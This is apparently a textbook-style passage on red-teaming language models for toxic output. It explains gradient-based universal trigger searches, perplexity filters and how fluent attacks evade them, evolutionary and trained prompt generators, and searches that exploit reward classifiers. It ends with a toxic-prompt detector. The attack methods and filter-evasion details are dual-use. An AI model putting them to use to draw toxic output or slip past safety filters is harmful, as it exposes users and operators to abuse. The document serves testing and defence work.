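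The search targeted racist text, using racist tweets as the target outputs and other tweets as the user inputs. Thirty handwritten statements with no user input later gave similar results, so the search needs very little data.

### Estimating which swap helps

The search improves the trigger one token at a time:

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with a neutral token, such as "the" repeated six times. Longer triggers are more effective, and shorter ones are harder to notice.
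2. Add the trigger to a batch of inputs, run the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the embedding of each trigger token, averaged over the batch.
4. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how every token in the vocabulary would change the loss, and shortlist the best ones, for example 20.
5. Move through the positions from left to right, run the model on the shortlisted swaps and keep the best few versions of the trigger, for example five.
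6. Repeat with new batches until no swap lowers the loss.

The estimate in step 4 is what makes the search affordable. If e is the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a candidate and g the gradient, then

change in loss ≈ (e′ − e)·g.

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, g = (0.5, −1), and the current token is at (1, 0). For a candidate at (0, 1), e′ − e is (−1, 1), and the estimated change is −1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −1.5. For a candidate at (2, 1), it is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = −0.5. Both swaps should lower the loss, but the search ranks the candidate at (0, 1) higher because its estimated decrease is larger.

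Ranking the whole vocabulary this way requires one dot product per token, which takes less computation than a single run of the model. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so trying every token in one position would take about 50,000 runs per batch. With a shortlist of 20 tokens and five surviving versions of the trigger, a full pass over a six-token trigger takes 520 runs per batch, 20 for the first position and 100 for each of the other five.

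The formula assumes the loss changes linearly, which is accurate only close to the current embedding, and a token swap can move far from it. In the toy example, the real loss might fall by 0.2 for the candidate at (0, 1) and by 0.4 for the one at (2, 1). The search therefore runs the model on the shortlist before choosing a swap. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking a small step along the gradient and then moving to the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly.

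Restarting the search from different random triggers gave a similar final loss each time, which suggests that many effective triggers exist. Blocking one trigger therefore probably does not remove the weakness.

### Results on classifiers and GPT-2

The team first tested the method on a classifier of film reviews that labelled 86.2% of positive reviews correctly. A one-word trigger reduced this to 46%, a three-word trigger to 29.1%, and a ten-word trigger to 13%. They excluded words that express sentiment, because the search could otherwise put "amazing" in front of a negative review and produce an invalid test case.

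The rule doesn't cover the experiment on natural language inference, where a single added word made one model label 99.43% of entailments as contradictions. Some of the strongest triggers there are negations, which can reverse the sentence that follows, so the new label may sometimes be right. But words that merely occur often with "contradiction" in the training data, including a noun with no negative meaning, also reduced accuracy on entailments from about 89% to between 1% and 4%. These triggers showed that the model had learned to rely on single words that happened to go with a label, which a developer can fix.

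For text generation, the team searched for a six-token trigger on the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They read 100 samples the model generated from the trigger and judged 98% to be "racial and/or offensive" and 63% to contain an explicitly racist statement. The 63% figure is more useful, because the trigger includes the name of an ethnic group and a sample might count as "racial" just for staying on that subject. The study also has a good control for this figure. When the input was only the group's name, 2% of 100 samples were explicitly racist.

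These rates are per sample, so the closest comparison is the GPT-2 replication described earlier, in which about 4% of continuations from non-toxic prompts scored as toxic. The measures differ, but a trigger that works more than half the time is far outside the model's ordinary behaviour.

GPT-2 was not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, and the printed samples from its larger version were generated from the trigger alone. An application would surround the trigger with its own instruction and the user's text, either of which could weaken the trigger's effect.

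### Why triggers are garbled and how filters catch them

The 2019 objective does not reward readable triggers, and nearly all token sequences are unreadable. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 1.6 × 10^28 six-token triggers. If about 40 tokens could plausibly come next at each position, only about 4 × 10^9 of these triggers would be fluent. A search that ignores fluency is therefore very unlikely to end at a fluent trigger.

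Perplexity measures this directly. For a text of N tokens, it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2019 search on a chatbot. The resulting triggers had an average perplexity of about 10 million under GPT-2, compared with 39 for the chatbot's ordinary conversations. A perplexity of 39 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 39, taking the geometric average. GPT-2 gave the tokens in the triggers much lower probabilities than the 1 in 50,000 that each would get from random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

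A perplexity filter rejects any text that scores above a threshold. If it averages over the whole input, a long message can hide a short trigger. Suppose six tokens with a perplexity of 10 million precede 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 39. Leaving aside how the two parts affect each other, the whole text has a perplexity of

exp((6 × ln 10,000,000 + 100 × ln 39) / 106) ≈ 79,

which may well pass. A windowed filter instead scores every run of, say, ten tokens. The window with the trigger and four ordinary tokens has a perplexity of about 69,000, so it stands out.

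Later researchers have used similar searches to find suffixes that make safety-trained models answer requests they would otherwise refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both kinds of filter on such suffixes. Both caught every suffix from a search without a fluency term, and neither flagged any of the plain requests in the dataset. But the windowed filter couldn't have flagged a plain request, because its threshold was the highest perplexity of any window in those same requests. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) set its threshold in a similar way, at the lowest value that let all the original prompts through.

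A threshold set like this still produces false alarms on new text. If it equals the highest score among n harmless prompts, a new harmless prompt from the same source has about a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it, or about 1% for n = 100. The rate could be much higher for text from another source. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so one threshold may not suit all topics. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of tests for generative models, cites a finding by Alon and Kamfonas that perplexity alone can produce many false alarms.

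Perplexity filters can also miss fluent attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity filter at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluently worded attacks, 346 of which had succeeded. The filter flagged none of them for perplexity at any threshold. A tester can use such a filter to catch garbled triggers, but not to rule out naturally worded toxic prompts.

### Searching for fluent triggers

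In theory, requiring a trigger to be fluent cannot make it more effective, because a search of all sequences includes the fluent ones. This is guaranteed only if the search finds the best sequence, which a greedy search over tokens rarely does, and if a lower loss means more toxic output. But the loss measures the probability of a few target texts, not toxicity itself. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether a fluency requirement makes triggers less effective in practice.

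*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports successful triggers that looked natural to people, but leaves the best balance between success and naturalness to future work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) looks for natural triggers for sentiment analysis and also retrains the classifier on the triggers it finds. When *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* added a perplexity penalty to its search, the strings could almost always pass the filter on the whole text. Only 17% to 32% passed the windowed filter, depending on their length, so making every part of a string fluent is harder than lowering its average perplexity.

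Mehrabi and colleagues tested two ways to make toxicity triggers fluent. The first adds the log probability of the trigger's tokens to the objective. The published formula weights each trigger token and each target output token equally, with no parameter to adjust the balance. The resulting triggers are less garbled than the originals, but they are unrelated to the conversation in which they appear.

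In their second method, a chatbot writes the message. The search finds only single-token triggers. The chatbot receives these triggers and the conversation so far, then writes ten candidate messages. Toxicity classifiers score the candidates, and a selection rule picks one. The message fits the conversation because the chatbot wrote it as the next turn.

The experiment used DialoGPT, a small chatbot model, on both sides of 100 conversations. Half started from neutral topics in a Wikipedia-based dataset and half from more sensitive topics on Reddit. The attacking side sent its message on the third turn, and the team checked whether the other side's reply was toxic.

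| Text | Average perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|
| Triggers from the 2019 search | about 10,000,000 |
| Triggers from the search with a fluency term | about 10,000 |
| Messages written by the chatbot | about 160 |
| Ordinary conversations | about 39 |

At 10,000, the triggers from the search with a fluency term would still be easy to filter. The chatbot's messages are much closer to ordinary conversation, so a filter that caught most of them would probably also flag many messages from real users.

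Three crowd workers rated each of 100 conversations per attack, for 900 ratings in total. They scored fluency, relevance and coherence from 1 to 3 and marked each reply as toxic or not. The chatbot's messages scored highest on all three qualities, and the original triggers scored very poorly. Agreement between the workers was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between 0.44 and 0.59.

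According to the workers, all three attacks produced toxic replies about 20% of the time. Among the automatic classifiers, Perspective and Toxic-bert (from Detoxify) ranked the two fluent methods higher, while a third ranked the original triggers higher. The experiment therefore shows no clear loss of effectiveness from fluency, but it could easily have missed one, because with 100 conversations per attack and a rate near 20%, differences of up to about 11 percentage points could be due to chance.

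Another drawback of the fluent messages was that the effective ones were toxic themselves. Mehrabi and colleagues compared three rules for choosing among the ten candidates. The table gives Perspective scores over the 100 conversations.

| Rule | Average score of the message | Average score of the reply | Highest score of a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic candidate | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.93 |
| Least toxic candidate above a threshold | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
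| Least toxic candidate | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

The paper uses "imperceptible" to describe only the fluency of its attacks. A toxicity classifier on the input would still flag many of the messages chosen by the most effective rule. The least toxic messages are more worrying because they are harder for the classifier to catch. None scored above 0.45 for toxicity, yet at least one drew a reply that scored 0.64.

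It is also unclear how much the one-token triggers contribute. The study has no comparison with the most toxic of ten messages written without a trigger, and toxic messages tend to provoke toxic replies anyway. Masking the trigger token in the chosen message did prevent 75% of the toxic replies under the most effective rule, so the token seems to matter. The other 25% must have had another cause, such as toxic words the chatbot added after the trigger.

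### Masking the words responsible

Mehrabi and colleagues also tested a defence that changes a toxic reply without changing the subject. After the chatbot writes a reply, the defence works as follows:

1. Toxic-bert checks the reply. If it isn't toxic, the chatbot sends it.
2. If it is toxic, an attribution method finds the token in the reply that contributed most to this verdict.
3. A second attribution method finds the token in the user's message that did most to make the chatbot write the toxic token.
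4. The defence masks that token in the message, and the chatbot writes a new reply.
5. The process repeats until Toxic-bert accepts the reply.

The defence removed all toxic replies according to Toxic-bert, but this was almost guaranteed because the loop ends only when Toxic-bert no longer classifies the reply as toxic. The number of repetitions is more informative. Masking one token was enough for every attack except the search with a fluency term, where about 10% of cases needed two or three masked tokens.

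In a test on GPT-2 with the 100,000 prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, one round of masking reduced the number of toxic continuations by 81% when measured with Toxic-bert, but by only 31% with Perspective and 23% with the third classifier. Much of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from text that Toxic-bert classifies as non-toxic and the other classifiers don't.

The team compared the defence with a simpler one by Xu and colleagues, which answers a toxic reply by proposing a new topic from a list of safe ones. Crowd workers rated 27 conversations per defence and found the masking defence more fluent and more relevant. The sample is small, but the difference in relevance is plausible because a sudden change of topic ignores what the user said.

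Masking can also remove meaning from the user's message. If someone writes "My brother called me an idiot again" and the chatbot replies with an insult, the defence may mask "idiot", and the new reply may not address why the user is upset. The paper acknowledges that the defence can fail when no single token makes a sentence toxic.

### Whether triggers carry over to other models

A tester without access to a model's weights could search for a trigger on an open model and then try it on the closed one. In the 2019 study, the trigger found on the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 produced explicitly racist text 63% of the time on that model and 58% of the time on the 345-million-parameter version. The two models belong to the same family, however, so this is an easy case for transfer.

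Results were much less consistent on reading comprehension, where a trigger is meant to make the model return a chosen answer. A trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on the model used for the search and 49.7% on a version with different embeddings. For "who" questions, the rates were 48.3% and 4.2%, respectively. The 72% in the paper's abstract comes from a "why" trigger shortened by removing tokens while querying the second model. Searching on two models at once improved transfer for most question types.

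*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tests whether triggers transfer among 13 open models and finds that transfer is inconsistent, even between two sizes of Llama 2. The paper claims that the search it tested doesn't reliably find transferable triggers, not that none exist.

More recent studies support this qualified view. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call transfer "empirically well-established", but they also find that success depends on the model, the prompt and the suffix. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of four models, and with that many attempts, some suffixes can transfer even if any single one is unlikely to. Meade and colleagues asked whether a trigger carries over to most other models, which is a much stricter test.

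In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) searched for a suffix that makes models answer in German, a behaviour that is easy to check and involves no toxic text. He reports that the suffix transfers well to other prompts and models. Safety training doesn't discourage answering in German, though, so the result may not hold for toxic output.

Changes to a single model can also stop a trigger from working. In *Snare* (2026), suffixes found on base models never succeeded on versions adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The adaptation was part of a defence against such searches, so ordinary fine-tuning may have a smaller effect. Testers should still repeat the search after an update, because the failure of an old trigger doesn't show that the new version has none.

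### What a found trigger tells a tester

A trigger proves that some input makes the model produce the unwanted output. It gives almost no information about how often users will encounter that output, because the search selected the string for causing it. The 63% from the 2019 study is the failure rate when the trigger is present. The failure rate in use also depends on how often the trigger appears in real input.

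Users would practically never type a garbled trigger by accident. If GPT-2's probabilities matched what people type, a particular six-token string with a perplexity of 10 million would have a probability of about 10^−42. Fluent triggers are more likely to resemble real messages, and Mehrabi and colleagues point out that ordinary users could type them unintentionally. But their 20% rate also comes from messages that the attacker selected, so a tester needs a sample of real conversations to estimate how often users receive toxic replies.

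The chance that a user enters a trigger sequence by accident matters less if someone wants the application to fail. An attacker only has to copy the sequence, and one person can publish it for many others to use. The risk then depends on who can add text to the input, whether in a chat message or in a document that the application retrieves.

Before reporting a trigger, the tester should run it inside the complete input, with the application's instruction and a range of user messages, and compare the results with those from the same inputs without the trigger. Removing or replacing one token at a time can also help find the cause. In the GPT-2 experiment, the trigger still worked when the team replaced the group's name with another group's, so blocking the original name would not have fixed the model.

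## Generating toxic prompts that read naturally

To get readable prompts, a tester can have a second language model write them instead of assembling them token by token. The model under test answers each prompt, a classifier scores the answer, and the score guides what the second model writes next. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) treats natural wording as a requirement for an effective attack, since perplexity filters catch garbled text. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

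### The search loop in EvoTox

EvoTox, the search method from *How Toxic Can You Get?*, needs only black-box access. It uses a (1 + λ) evolution strategy, where the 1 stands for a single parent prompt and λ is the number of rewrites, or offspring, in each generation:

1. Take a seed prompt from a dataset, send it to the model under test and score the reply.
2. Ask a second model, the prompt generator, for λ rewrites of the parent. Each request names a different kind of toxic reply to aim for.
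3. Send each rewrite to the model under test in a new chat, and score the replies.
4. If the best rewrite scores at least as high as the parent, make it the new parent. Otherwise, keep the old one.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The score is the highest of six Perspective ratings, which cover categories such as insults, threats and profanity. This table follows two generations with λ = 3 and invented scores:

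| Generation | Prompt | Score of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | How do I ask my flatmate to wash up? | 0.03 |
| 1 | How do I ask my flatmate to wash up for once? | 0.05 |
| 1 | Why does my flatmate never wash up? | 0.08 |
| 1 | What would a grumpy landlord say about my flatmate's washing-up? | 0.21 |
| 2 | What would a tired landlord say about my flatmate's washing-up? | 0.12 |
| 2 | What would a grumpy landlord write about it in a letter? | 0.17 |
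| 2 | What would a grumpy pirate say about my flatmate's washing-up? | 0.26 |

The landlord prompt becomes the parent after the first generation, and the pirate prompt replaces it after the second. If the pirate prompt had scored only 0.19, the landlord prompt would have remained the parent.

A rewrite doesn't have to keep the meaning of its parent prompt, so the search can drift from a question about washing-up to a request for a rant. The score also doesn't account for the prompt itself, so a rewrite can become offensive without penalty.

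EvoTox samples the model's replies at random, which makes a single score unreliable. The landlord prompt might score 0.21 once and 0.09 the next time. The published procedure does not rescore the parent prompt, so one unusually toxic reply can keep a mediocre prompt in place for several generations. As with ABS, a few reruns would show how much of a final score is due to chance.

The paper also tests variants of the loop. One gives the prompt generator the parent's score, and another adds a history of earlier rewrites. A third halves every score above 0.35 to move the search away from prompts it can no longer improve. A parent that scored 0.40 then counts as 0.20, so a rewrite that scores 0.25 can replace it.

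### How well EvoTox works

The experiment tested four safety-trained models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Vicuna 13B and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. A fifth model, a version of Vicuna without safety training, only generated prompts. The seeds came from HarmfulQA, a set of about 1,900 questions that could draw harmful answers. Each run was limited to 50 tests, with five rewrites in each of ten generations. The team ran every pairing of tested model and prompt generator 100 times.

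The paper compares EvoTox with several baselines: random search, two datasets of harmful instructions, a collection of handwritten jailbreak templates, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks using token probabilities. The effect size is the chance that a random run of one method scores higher than a random run of the other, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and 1 means the first method always scores higher. EvoTox's effect size was above 0.9 against every baseline.

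Random search is the most informative baseline. Like EvoTox, it keeps the highest-scoring of 50 replies, so luck alone can't explain EvoTox's lead. The comparison with AutoDAN is less informative. AutoDAN only searches for prompts that the model won't refuse, and it had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods, but a reply that complies calmly gets a low toxicity score.

Replies may not be very toxic even when the effect size is large. In preliminary runs, the average toxicity score levelled off at about 0.35, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. Many runs therefore probably ended without a reply that most studies would count as toxic.

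Telling the prompt generator the parent's score made little difference on average, and adding the history made results worse in nearly every pairing. The halving variant reached the highest single score in six of the 11 pairings (54%), compared with one (9%) for the basic version. This is weak evidence because there are few pairings and each highest score is the maximum over 100 runs. The choice of prompt generator mattered more. Using the Vicuna model without safety training worked better than having a model write prompts for itself, but larger generators did not consistently improve results.

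The search adds little time. The model under test took about 10 seconds to reply, and the classifier took about 0.1 seconds to score each reply. Writing the prompts made EvoTox 22% to 35% slower than the baselines on the three models the team ran on its own machines.

Eighty-one people compared the fluency of pairs of prompts on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0.5 means that one prompt is slightly more fluent. They rated EvoTox's prompts more fluent than the jailbreak templates (by 0.50) and AutoDAN's prompts (by 0.13), but less fluent than the original HarmfulQA questions (by 0.14). Only the difference from the templates is large enough to matter much, and the raters agreed only slightly on it. A prompt can also be fluent but unlikely in practice, such as a grammatical request for insults on a cinema's website.

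Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists then rated replies from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Replies to evolved prompts averaged 4.5, and replies to the seeds 1.6. *How Toxic Can You Get?* claims in its introduction that people found EvoTox's replies more toxic than those from the baseline methods, but this part of the study compared them only with replies to the seeds.

An average rating of 4.5 is surprisingly high given that the search's scores levelled off near 0.35. Perspective may have missed implied hatred that the experts recognised, in which case EvoTox finds worse failures than its scores indicate. Alternatively, the contrast with bland replies to the seeds may have raised the ratings. Once Jigsaw closes Perspective, EvoTox will need another classifier, and the halving variant will need a new threshold because 0.35 is specific to Perspective's scores.

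### Evolving many prompts at once

EvoTox keeps a single parent, so each run explores only one line of rewrites. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) instead keeps a population of prompts. In each generation, it picks two or three parents and rewrites each in ten ways, such as replacing a word with its antonym, adding typos or translating the prompt into Hindi and back. It also merges pairs of parents in two ways. This gives 22 to 36 new prompts, before the search discards invalid ones. Llama 3.1 8B both generated the prompts and was the model under test. Shelar and Desell ran the search ten times for 50 generations each, starting from 100 harmful questions.

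Rewrites from each of the 12 operators lowered the toxicity score by 0.06 to 0.18 on average. The search therefore progressed only by keeping the rewrites that raised it.

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word changes work best, but their results don't clearly support this. Antonym replacement produced an elite prompt, one that scores close to the best so far, in 6.3% of attempts. An operator adapted from EvoTox, which shows the generator the ten most toxic prompts and their scores, did so in 8.3% of attempts, even though 44% of its attempts were invalid. Only one of the 66 pairwise differences in this rate was statistically significant, and it involved neither of these operators. The paper also counts the adapted operator's average score drop of 0.18 against it, but that drop is measured from the best of the ten prompts the generator was shown, while the other mutation operators are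 measured from an ordinary parent.

The team then ran 437 elite prompts on six other models. The average score was 0.342 on the original model and between 0.158 and 0.240 on the others, a drop of 30% to 54%. Scores would probably also drop somewhat in a second run on the original model, because the search scored each prompt only once, and prompts that happened to draw an unusually toxic reply were more likely to become elite. Such a run would show how much of the drop is due to changing models.

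The paper's results contradict its conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family. Qwen 2.5 7B had the highest average, 0.240, while the two smaller Llama models averaged 0.158 and 0.193. One of those Llama models refused or gave another invalid response to 44% of the prompts.

### Training a model to write toxic prompts

EvoTox and ToxSearch use a prompt generator without changing its weights. Other researchers train the generator, which takes more work at first but then produces new prompts with little further work.

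The simplest way is to collect prompts that have already worked and train a model to imitate them. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, sent large samples of comments from Reddit and from the politics board of the forum 4chan to two chatbots. They used Perspective to sort comments and replies into toxic and non-toxic, with a threshold of 0.5. For 4chan comments sent to a small version of the chatbot BlenderBot, the results were:

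| | Toxic reply | Non-toxic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comment | 3.17% | 24.98% |
| Non-toxic comment | 5.21% | 66.64% |

About 62% of the toxic replies followed a non-toxic comment, because most comments were non-toxic. Toxic comments drew toxic replies more often, 11.3% of the time compared with 7.3% for non-toxic comments. For the Reddit comments, between 0.5% and 1.5% of all exchanges combined a non-toxic comment with a toxic reply.

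Si and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on the non-toxic comments that had drawn toxic replies. The comments it generated succeeded 23.5% of the time on the second chatbot, TwitterBot, but only 2.7% of the time on the small BlenderBot. Ordinary non-toxic comments from 4chan succeeded 7.3% of the time on the same BlenderBot, so reusing existing comments seems to have worked better there than training a generator. On three chatbots that weren't used to collect the training data, the generated comments succeeded between 3.3% and 8.3% of the time. A safety filter reduced this to between 0.5% and 3.8%, but it also made the chatbots much less useful.

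Imitation can only reproduce the kinds of prompts in its training data. With reinforcement learning, the generator instead tries out its own prompts and adjusts its weights to earn a higher reward. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, point out that if developers already have a good classifier for the failure, they can simply filter the output with it, so a search adds little. Their method therefore builds the classifier as part of the test:

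1. Explore: collect many outputs from the model under test, group them by their embeddings, and sample from every group so that rare kinds of output are included.
2. Establish: label the sample and train classifiers on the labels.
3. Exploit: train a generator to write prompts whose outputs the classifiers consider harmful.

They tried this on the largest version of GPT-2, starting from 80,000 sentences. The generator's reward combined the classifiers' confidence that the output was toxic with a diversity term, which measured how far apart the prompts in a batch were in the model's embedding space. With the trained generator, 31% of outputs were toxic, compared with less than 1% without it. However, the toxicity labels came from an existing classifier instead of human labellers, with a threshold of only 0.1. If the 31% uses the same threshold, it would be lower at the usual 0.5. The published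 prompts also repeat words and break off mid-phrase, so they read only partly like natural text.

ASTPrompter, by Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, adds natural wording to the reward. It takes a harmless conversation s, to which the generator adds text a and the model under test replies with s′. The reward is

α U(s′) + ζ U(a, s′) + γ log p(a | s) / (length of a).

U is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard 3, for the reply alone in the first term and for both texts together in the second. The last term is γ times the negative logarithm of the perplexity of a, as measured by the model under test. The weights α, ζ and γ set how much each term counts. With γ = 0.25, a text with a perplexity of 80 scores about 0.35 lower on the last term than one with a perplexity of 20, so its two safety terms must total at least that much more for it to rank as high.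 During training, the generator writes two candidate texts, the reward ranks them, and an optimiser adjusts the generator's weights to favour the higher-scoring one.

On Llama 3.1 8B, 39.0% of replies to ASTPrompter's prompts were unsafe, compared with 7.4% for the best baseline, a copy of Llama fine-tuned on RealToxicityPrompts. Average perplexity was about 39 for ASTPrompter, 34 for that baseline and 21 for text from the untuned model. Hardy and colleagues state in their abstract that their prompts succeed about five times as often and are 2.1 times more likely to occur, but the two figures use different baselines. The second fits a comparison with AdvPrompter, another trained generator, whose prompts had a perplexity of about 83.

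The results come from a single run on models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and Llama Guard 3 provided both the reward and the final evaluation. The reward also does not discourage the generator from producing offensive text itself, because U(a, s′) can be high when only a is offensive.

In ASTPrompter's transfer tests, the generator trained against Mistral 7B drew replies with an average unsafe probability of 0.66 to 0.76 from all four models, including Mistral itself. The generator trained against TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters, averaged only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same models. The results therefore depended almost entirely on the generator, not the model under test. ASTPrompter seems to find text that any untuned model will continue in a similar way, which makes it a poor tool for comparing the safety of different models.

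### One failure found many times

Once a generator has found a wording that gets a high reward, repeating it yields more reward than trying something new. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it can lead a search to count the same failure a hundred times.

When Casper and colleagues removed the diversity term from the reward, the generator's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic. In a second experiment without the term, 61 of 100 prompts were identical. The first result is strange because a generator normally collapses onto prompts that work. It may have failed to learn at all, or it may have found text that the reward classifiers classified as toxic but the separate labelling classifier didn't.

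Shelar and Desell had a similar problem. Early versions of ToxSearch kept a fixed number of prompts, and the population soon converged on one topic without finding toxic replies. The final version treats every prompt with at least 70% of the best score as elite, however many there are, so near-copies of the best prompt can no longer push out a good prompt on another topic.

Another remedy is to change what the generator learns to do. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* trains it as a GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce outputs in proportion to their reward instead of looking for the single best one. The reward for a prompt x is

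R(x) = p(x) × exp(T(x) / β),

where p(x) is the prompt's probability under an ordinary language model, T(x) is the expected toxicity of the reply, and β controls how much toxicity counts. With β = 0.1, a prompt with an expected toxicity of 0.9 gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an equally natural prompt with 0.4. Two very different prompts with the same reward should appear equally often, whereas a generator that only maximises its reward could use one of them and ignore the other.

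Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that even this method concentrated on failures that were easy to find. At regular intervals during the search, they therefore fine-tune the model under test to refuse the prompts found so far and restart the generator from its original weights. The old prompts no longer earn a reward, so the restarted generator has to look for other weaknesses. The variety of prompts levelled off after five rounds, and the extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the training time.

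To compare the two methods, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with prompts from the other method. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The abstract describes this as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, which is misleading because the two rates come from different attacks on different models. The rates do suggest that Active Attacks covered nearly everything the GFlowNet had found, and much more.

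The method requires a copy of the model that the tester can fine-tune. Since later rounds attack a modified copy, the tester should check that the prompts from those rounds work on the original. Teaching a model to refuse everything the search finds can also make it refuse reasonable questions. One of the paper's example prompts is a question about whether it is wrong to dislike someone of another race, which a user could ask in good faith. Yun and colleagues checked that the fine-tuned model kept its scores on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but these benchmarks do not measure such refusals.

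### Measuring diversity

The usual measure of diversity is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of the prompts. Yun and colleagues found that this distance can be high even when the prompts all ask for much the same thing, such as several differently worded requests for somebody's address. They propose a categorical distance, which uses Llama Guard's list of harm categories. Two prompts have a distance of 0 if they belong to the same category and 1 if they don't. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of prompts in each category, the average distance is about

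D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …).

If 90 of 100 prompts concern privacy and 10 concern violence, D = 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. If the prompts are spread evenly over five categories, D = 0.80. The value 1/(1 − D) is easier to interpret, because it gives the number of equally common categories that would produce the same D. It is 1.2 for the first set and 5 for the second.

The result depends on the list of categories. A set of prompts that elicits abuse against a dozen different groups could have a distance of 0, because all of the abuse falls under hate, so it makes sense to report both distances.

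A measure of diversity also stops being a useful check once it is part of the reward. One baseline in *Active Attacks* earned extra reward for prompts whose embeddings were far apart. Its prompts had a fairly high cosine distance but still fell into few categories. The same may apply to the diversity term that Casper and colleagues used, since their generators kept producing prompts about a few subjects, such as women, gay men and the police.

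The EvoTox and ToxSearch papers don't measure the diversity of the prompts they found. EvoTox comes closest by counting how often each of its five kinds of rewrite won a generation. Rewrites aimed at racist replies won up to 32% of the time and those aimed at homophobic replies up to 30%, whereas each kind would have won 20% of the time if all had done equally well. No single kind dominated, but the counts don't measure how often the same wording was repeated.

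### Prompts that exploit the classifier

A search that maximises a classifier's score will find the classifier's mistakes as well as the model's. For example, in their second experiment, Casper and colleagues tried to make a version of GPT-3 produce false statements, and trained one set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of true and false claims. By the end of the search, these classifiers labelled 95% of the model's outputs as false, but the outputs did not tend to be untrue. Most were toxic or described violent events, without making any claim that could be true or false. The classifiers had learned from well-formed claims and had only two labels, neither of which was correct for such text.

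Before the search began, the CREAK classifiers labelled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, while people labelled 22% as false and 18% as neither true nor false. This gap was a warning sign. Any tester can make the same comparison with a few hundred human labels.

The team also trained classifiers on 20,000 of GPT-3's own statements, which people had labelled true, false or neither. The share of outputs classified as false rose from 30% to 74%, and many of them concerned American politics, a common subject of misinformation. This looks more like a real failure, but the same classifiers supplied both the 74% figure and the reward, and they recognised only 44% of the false statements in a validation set. Several of the published outputs are also too garbled to be clearly true or false. When ChatGPT supplied the labels instead, the generator exploited the classifiers again. ChatGPT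 agreed with the human labels on only 54% of the statements.

A second oracle that isn't used in the search can reveal this problem. If the first classifier's score keeps rising while the second's stays flat, the search is probably exploiting the first. But the second oracle must be independent. In the toxicity experiment by Casper and colleagues, the reward classifiers were trained on labels from the same classifier that later measured the 31%, so that measurement would have missed any mistakes they shared.

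Using a different classifier for the reward is not the same check. Yun and colleagues repeated their search this way and report that 87.35% of the replies were toxic. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one particular classifier, but not that an independent judge would agree with the verdicts. (The paper gives exactly the same figure, with the same standard deviation, for a separate experiment on the choice of generator, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

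A small sample of human labels can correct the failure count here too, and reviewers can focus on cases where the two oracles disagree. They should see each prompt with its reply, because a model that is rude when asked to play a grumpy pirate has a different fault from one that insults a user who asked for advice. They can also group the failures by cause. If 100 of 124 real failures are versions of the pirate prompt, the developer has at most 25 distinct problems to fix.

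## Detecting toxic prompts with embedding-based classifiers

Prompts that drew harmful replies in a test can also help train a detector, a classifier that checks each incoming prompt so that the application can refuse toxic ones instead of answering them. ToxicDetector, the grey-box detector by Liu and colleagues, uses embeddings because filters that look only at wording have trouble with disguised requests. Liu and colleagues reason that disguising a harmful request doesn't change what the person wants, so its embedding should stay close to those of similar requests.

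### How ToxicDetector works

The method has a preparation stage (steps 1 to 3) and a detection stage (steps 4 and 5):

1. Collect sample toxic prompts and have GPT-4o describe each one in a single general sentence. A question about getting into a neighbour's house might become "Seeks help with a burglary". Liu and colleagues call these descriptions concept prompts.
2. Ask a language model for five varied descriptions of each concept. Keep a new one only if its cosine similarity to the existing ones is below a threshold, such as 0.8, according to a separate embedding model called BGE-M3. Repeat until no new description passes.
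3. Run the model under test on the concept prompts and store the embedding of the last token at every layer.
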